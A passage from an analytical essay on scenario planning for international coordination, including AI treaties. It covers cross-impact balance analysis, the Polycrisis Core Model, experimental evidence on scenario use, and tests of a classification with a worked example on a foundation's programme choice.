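Some of CFG's exclusions are debatable. It discarded worlds without an AI treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both could be true if the front-runner were Chinese, because an American developer that is behind also counts as less than a year ahead. CFG also left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these worlds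 were unlikely. This is a reasonable way to choose what to discuss, but a planner who divided 100 percent probability among the remaining scenarios would overestimate the chance of misuse.

A study's funder can also influence its result. For *The future(s) of global governance* (2024), Saz-Carranza, Rueda-Sabater and colleagues built four scenarios for 2035 from twelve uncertainties, discarding combinations they considered incompatible. Their funder had already given them one word for each scenario: regressive, disjointed, incremental and transformational.

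*Cross-impact balance analysis* makes these judgments easier to inspect. The analyst divides the world into parts, lists a few possible states for each, and scores how each state would affect the states of every other part. A positive score means that one state promotes another, and a negative score means that it works against the other. The small example below uses invented judgments.

| If this is true | Effect on an enforced treaty | Effect on easy detection of breaches | Effect on low arms spending |
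|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced treaty | – | +2 | +3 |
| No enforced treaty | – | −1 | −2 |
| Easy detection | +2 | – | +1 |
| Hard detection | −2 | – | −1 |
| Low arms spending | +1 | 0 | – |
| High arms spending | −1 | −1 | – |

Opposite states always get opposite numbers, so easy detection has an effect of +2 on an enforced treaty and −2 on having none. The analyst must therefore balance every judgment in favour of one state with a judgment against another.

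To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the effects on each part from all the others. In a world with an enforced treaty, hard detection and low spending, the treaty gets −2 from hard detection and +1 from low spending. The total is −1, so the other parts work against the treaty and the scenario is inconsistent. If detection is easy instead, the treaty gets +3, detection gets +2 and low spending gets +4, so the other parts support each one. Of the eight possible scenarios, only this one and its exact opposite pass the test.

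Some inconsistent scenarios lead naturally to a consistent one. For example, if a world has an enforced treaty, easy detection and high spending, the treaty and easy detection favour low spending, and the world becomes consistent once spending falls. Counting the inconsistent scenarios that lead to each consistent one gives a rough measure of how strongly it attracts them.

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the whole world in 2040. The team, at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, divided the world into 11 parts, including the economy, climate, health, conflict and the world order. These parts have 45 possible states in total, which can combine in 4.05 million ways. The team made more than 1,800 judgments about how the states affect each other.

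Only 11 combinations were fully consistent. The team grouped nine similar ones as "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, inequality and authoritarian rule. This group attracted more than three million of the other combinations. Another, "Mad Max", is a general collapse and attracted about half a million. The last, the "Hope attractor", combines strong democracy with technological progress and attracted only about ten thousand.

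The model's five possible world orders nearly form a coordination scale, running from international fragmentation, through multipolarity and consolidated blocs, to a rules-based order and "thick global governance". But the Illiberal Decline grouping contains both fragmented worlds and worlds with consolidated blocs. This hides the difference that matters most to a planner interested in coordination, who should go back to the separate scenarios.

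Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures, but their method doesn't justify that claim. The world may not have settled into a stable state by 2040. The number of combinations that lead to a scenario also doesn't measure its probability, because some combinations are much more likely starting points than others.

The scoring raises further doubts. A larger number means the team was more confident about an effect, not that the effect is stronger. Adding the numbers counts three uncertain effects the same as one well-established effect, even if the uncertain ones would be much larger. A zero can mean that a state has no effect, that its effects cancel out or that the team didn't know. Several of the Illiberal Decline scenarios also have a consistency value of 0, the lowest that passes. In each of these, at least one part has another state that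 scores just as high, so changing one judgment by one point could make the scenario fail.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values influence their judgments, but expect that if they work carefully, the remaining errors will mostly cancel out. That seems optimistic for a single team, whose members may share the same mistaken views. They plan to publish the matrix so that other people can enter their own numbers, which would be a good way to test whether the errors cancel out. A planner could run a smaller version of this test by adding the coordination level to the matrix and asking two groups to fill it in separately.

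### Do sets of scenarios help?

Organisations have used scenarios for planning since the 1950s, but researchers have rarely tested whether this helps. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* says that the literature is full of apparent success stories, which are extremely weak scientific evidence because they don't reveal the method's limits.

Splitting possible futures into detailed paths can inflate estimates of their probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described an exercise in which experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that their probabilities first added up to 1.0, as they should. When the experts then gave a probability to each of many detailed paths, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions, the total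 rose to 1.58 on average.

Open-minded experts did worst in this exercise. Tetlock called people who combine many ideas "foxes" and people with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually made better forecasts, but here their probabilities added up to 2.09. Econlib (2006) reports that the error was greatest among foxes who specialised in the topic, and that the exercise made people raise their probabilities for events that never happened.

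Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100 percent doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up and an 80 percent chance of staying together. After imagining many kinds of breakup, the expert gives them a total of 78 percent but still gives staying together 80 percent. Scaling the total of 158 down to 100 leaves a 49 percent chance of breakup, more than twice the original figure. Collins reports that the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs' after this kind of adjustment.

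A planner can reduce the risk by giving each level a probability before writing any stories about it, then dividing that probability among the stories, however many there are. This matters a lot in a decision like the foundation's, where a difference of two percentage points can change the choice.

Evidence is mixed on whether using scenarios makes people more or less confident in their forecasts. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two earlier experiments. In 1993, Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, meaning they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident about forecasts for the next fifty years, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Only the second experiment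 had a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts who were helping American transport agencies plan for the next 30 years. Each expert judged a list of possible investments, such as roads and ports, before a one-day workshop. In the morning, experts worked with a single scenario. They divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, they compared results from all the scenarios.

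By the end of a day at a seaport, experts had changed 198 of 285 judgments, but their average confidence had hardly moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. There was also no overall change in confidence at a state transport department's workshop. After the morning at the seaport, experts who changed their minds about an investment became more favourable 63 percent of the time if it was useful in their scenario, and less favourable 69 percent of the time if it was wasteful. A planner who reads only one scenario may therefore come to prefer whatever works in it.

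A third workshop, at a federal agency, looked at flexibility. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 percent before the workshop to 50 percent afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. This shift is encouraging because flexibility is valuable when the level is uncertain, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the workshops had a control group, and the questionnaire told experts which options were more flexible. The statistical test also treated all 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people.

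Two laboratory studies found that scenario planning benefits decisions. In one, Meissner and Wulf (2013, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*) tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated this quality themselves.

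In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a business game in which a successful strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. If the same is true of governments, the strongest powers may be the slowest to adapt when the coordination level changes.

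It's even harder to show that scenarios lead to better results over many years. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that firms that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because successful firms are more likely to use them. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares one success with one failure and suggests that interviewing participants beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen.

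The evidence suggests that scenarios are useful for finding options and questioning old plans, but not for estimating probabilities without further checks. Some training may help with those checks. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that participants in a forecasting tournament became more accurate after less than an hour of training a year. They studied either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, and even the scenario course taught that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100 percent.

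### Tests of a useful classification

Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* lists well-known weaknesses of classifications. Categories may overlap or leave cases out, criteria may be arbitrary, and a classification may explain and predict very little. People may also start to treat the categories as real things. The order of the entry tests keeps the five levels from overlapping or leaving gaps, but the levels still need to be tested for the other weaknesses.

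**Two people using the levels should place the same world at the same level.** Grading each issue first and then applying a fixed rule to the whole world gives them a single answer. In 2002, an essay by Paul Raskin and others described six possible futures for the world, from one that relies on markets to a complete breakdown. Raskin returned to them in the Great Transition Initiative's *Which Future Are We Living In?* (2022) and concluded that the world was still a mixture of competing tendencies, though the proportions had changed. This may well be true, but a planner can't use a scheme that puts the world in every category at once to choose a plan.

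To measure agreement, two analysts could independently assign 20 described worlds to levels. Suppose they agree on 14, or 70 percent. If both use the five levels equally often, they would agree on 20 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved. Here it is (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.625, which is fairly good. But if both put 80 percent of the worlds at informal restraint and 5 percent at each other level, they would agree on 65 percent by chance, and the same 70 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.14. The test should therefore include worlds from every level. Using only examples from recent history would probably make the classification look more reliable than it is, because so many would be classified as informal restraint.

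Analysts may also agree about a finished scenario even though they would have built different ones themselves. Grand-Clément describes in *International Security in 2045* how a group with 15 core members reduced 73 factors to five scenarios for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. She expects that different experts would probably have produced different scenarios from the same material. So agreement on the scenarios' levels isn't evidence that the list of scenarios is complete.

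**Different levels should lead to different actions.** The foundation's three groups meet this standard, since each has a different best programme. If verification were best in all three, knowing the level would not help the foundation choose. Likewise, splitting a single agent and one enforced order into separate groups is worthwhile for the foundation only if it would then choose a different programme for at least one of them.

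**Early signs should help distinguish the levels.** Suppose rival powers let each other's inspectors into a few military sites as an experiment in 60 percent of worlds that are heading for enforced agreements, but in only 10 percent of the others. With the foundation's original probabilities, this sign has a 25 percent chance of appearing. If it does, the probability of enforced agreements rises from 0.30 to 0.72, and verification becomes by far the best programme, with an expected value of 6.4. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.16, and constraints become slightly better than safeguards, at 3.9 against 3.8.

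A foundation that waited for this sign would get about 4.5 on average, compared with 3.9 if it chose now. That gain of about 0.6 is far smaller than the 4.3 it would gain from perfect knowledge, but it is still useful if waiting does little harm. A speech in favour of cooperation is worth nothing as a sign if leaders are equally likely to give one whatever level their world is heading for.
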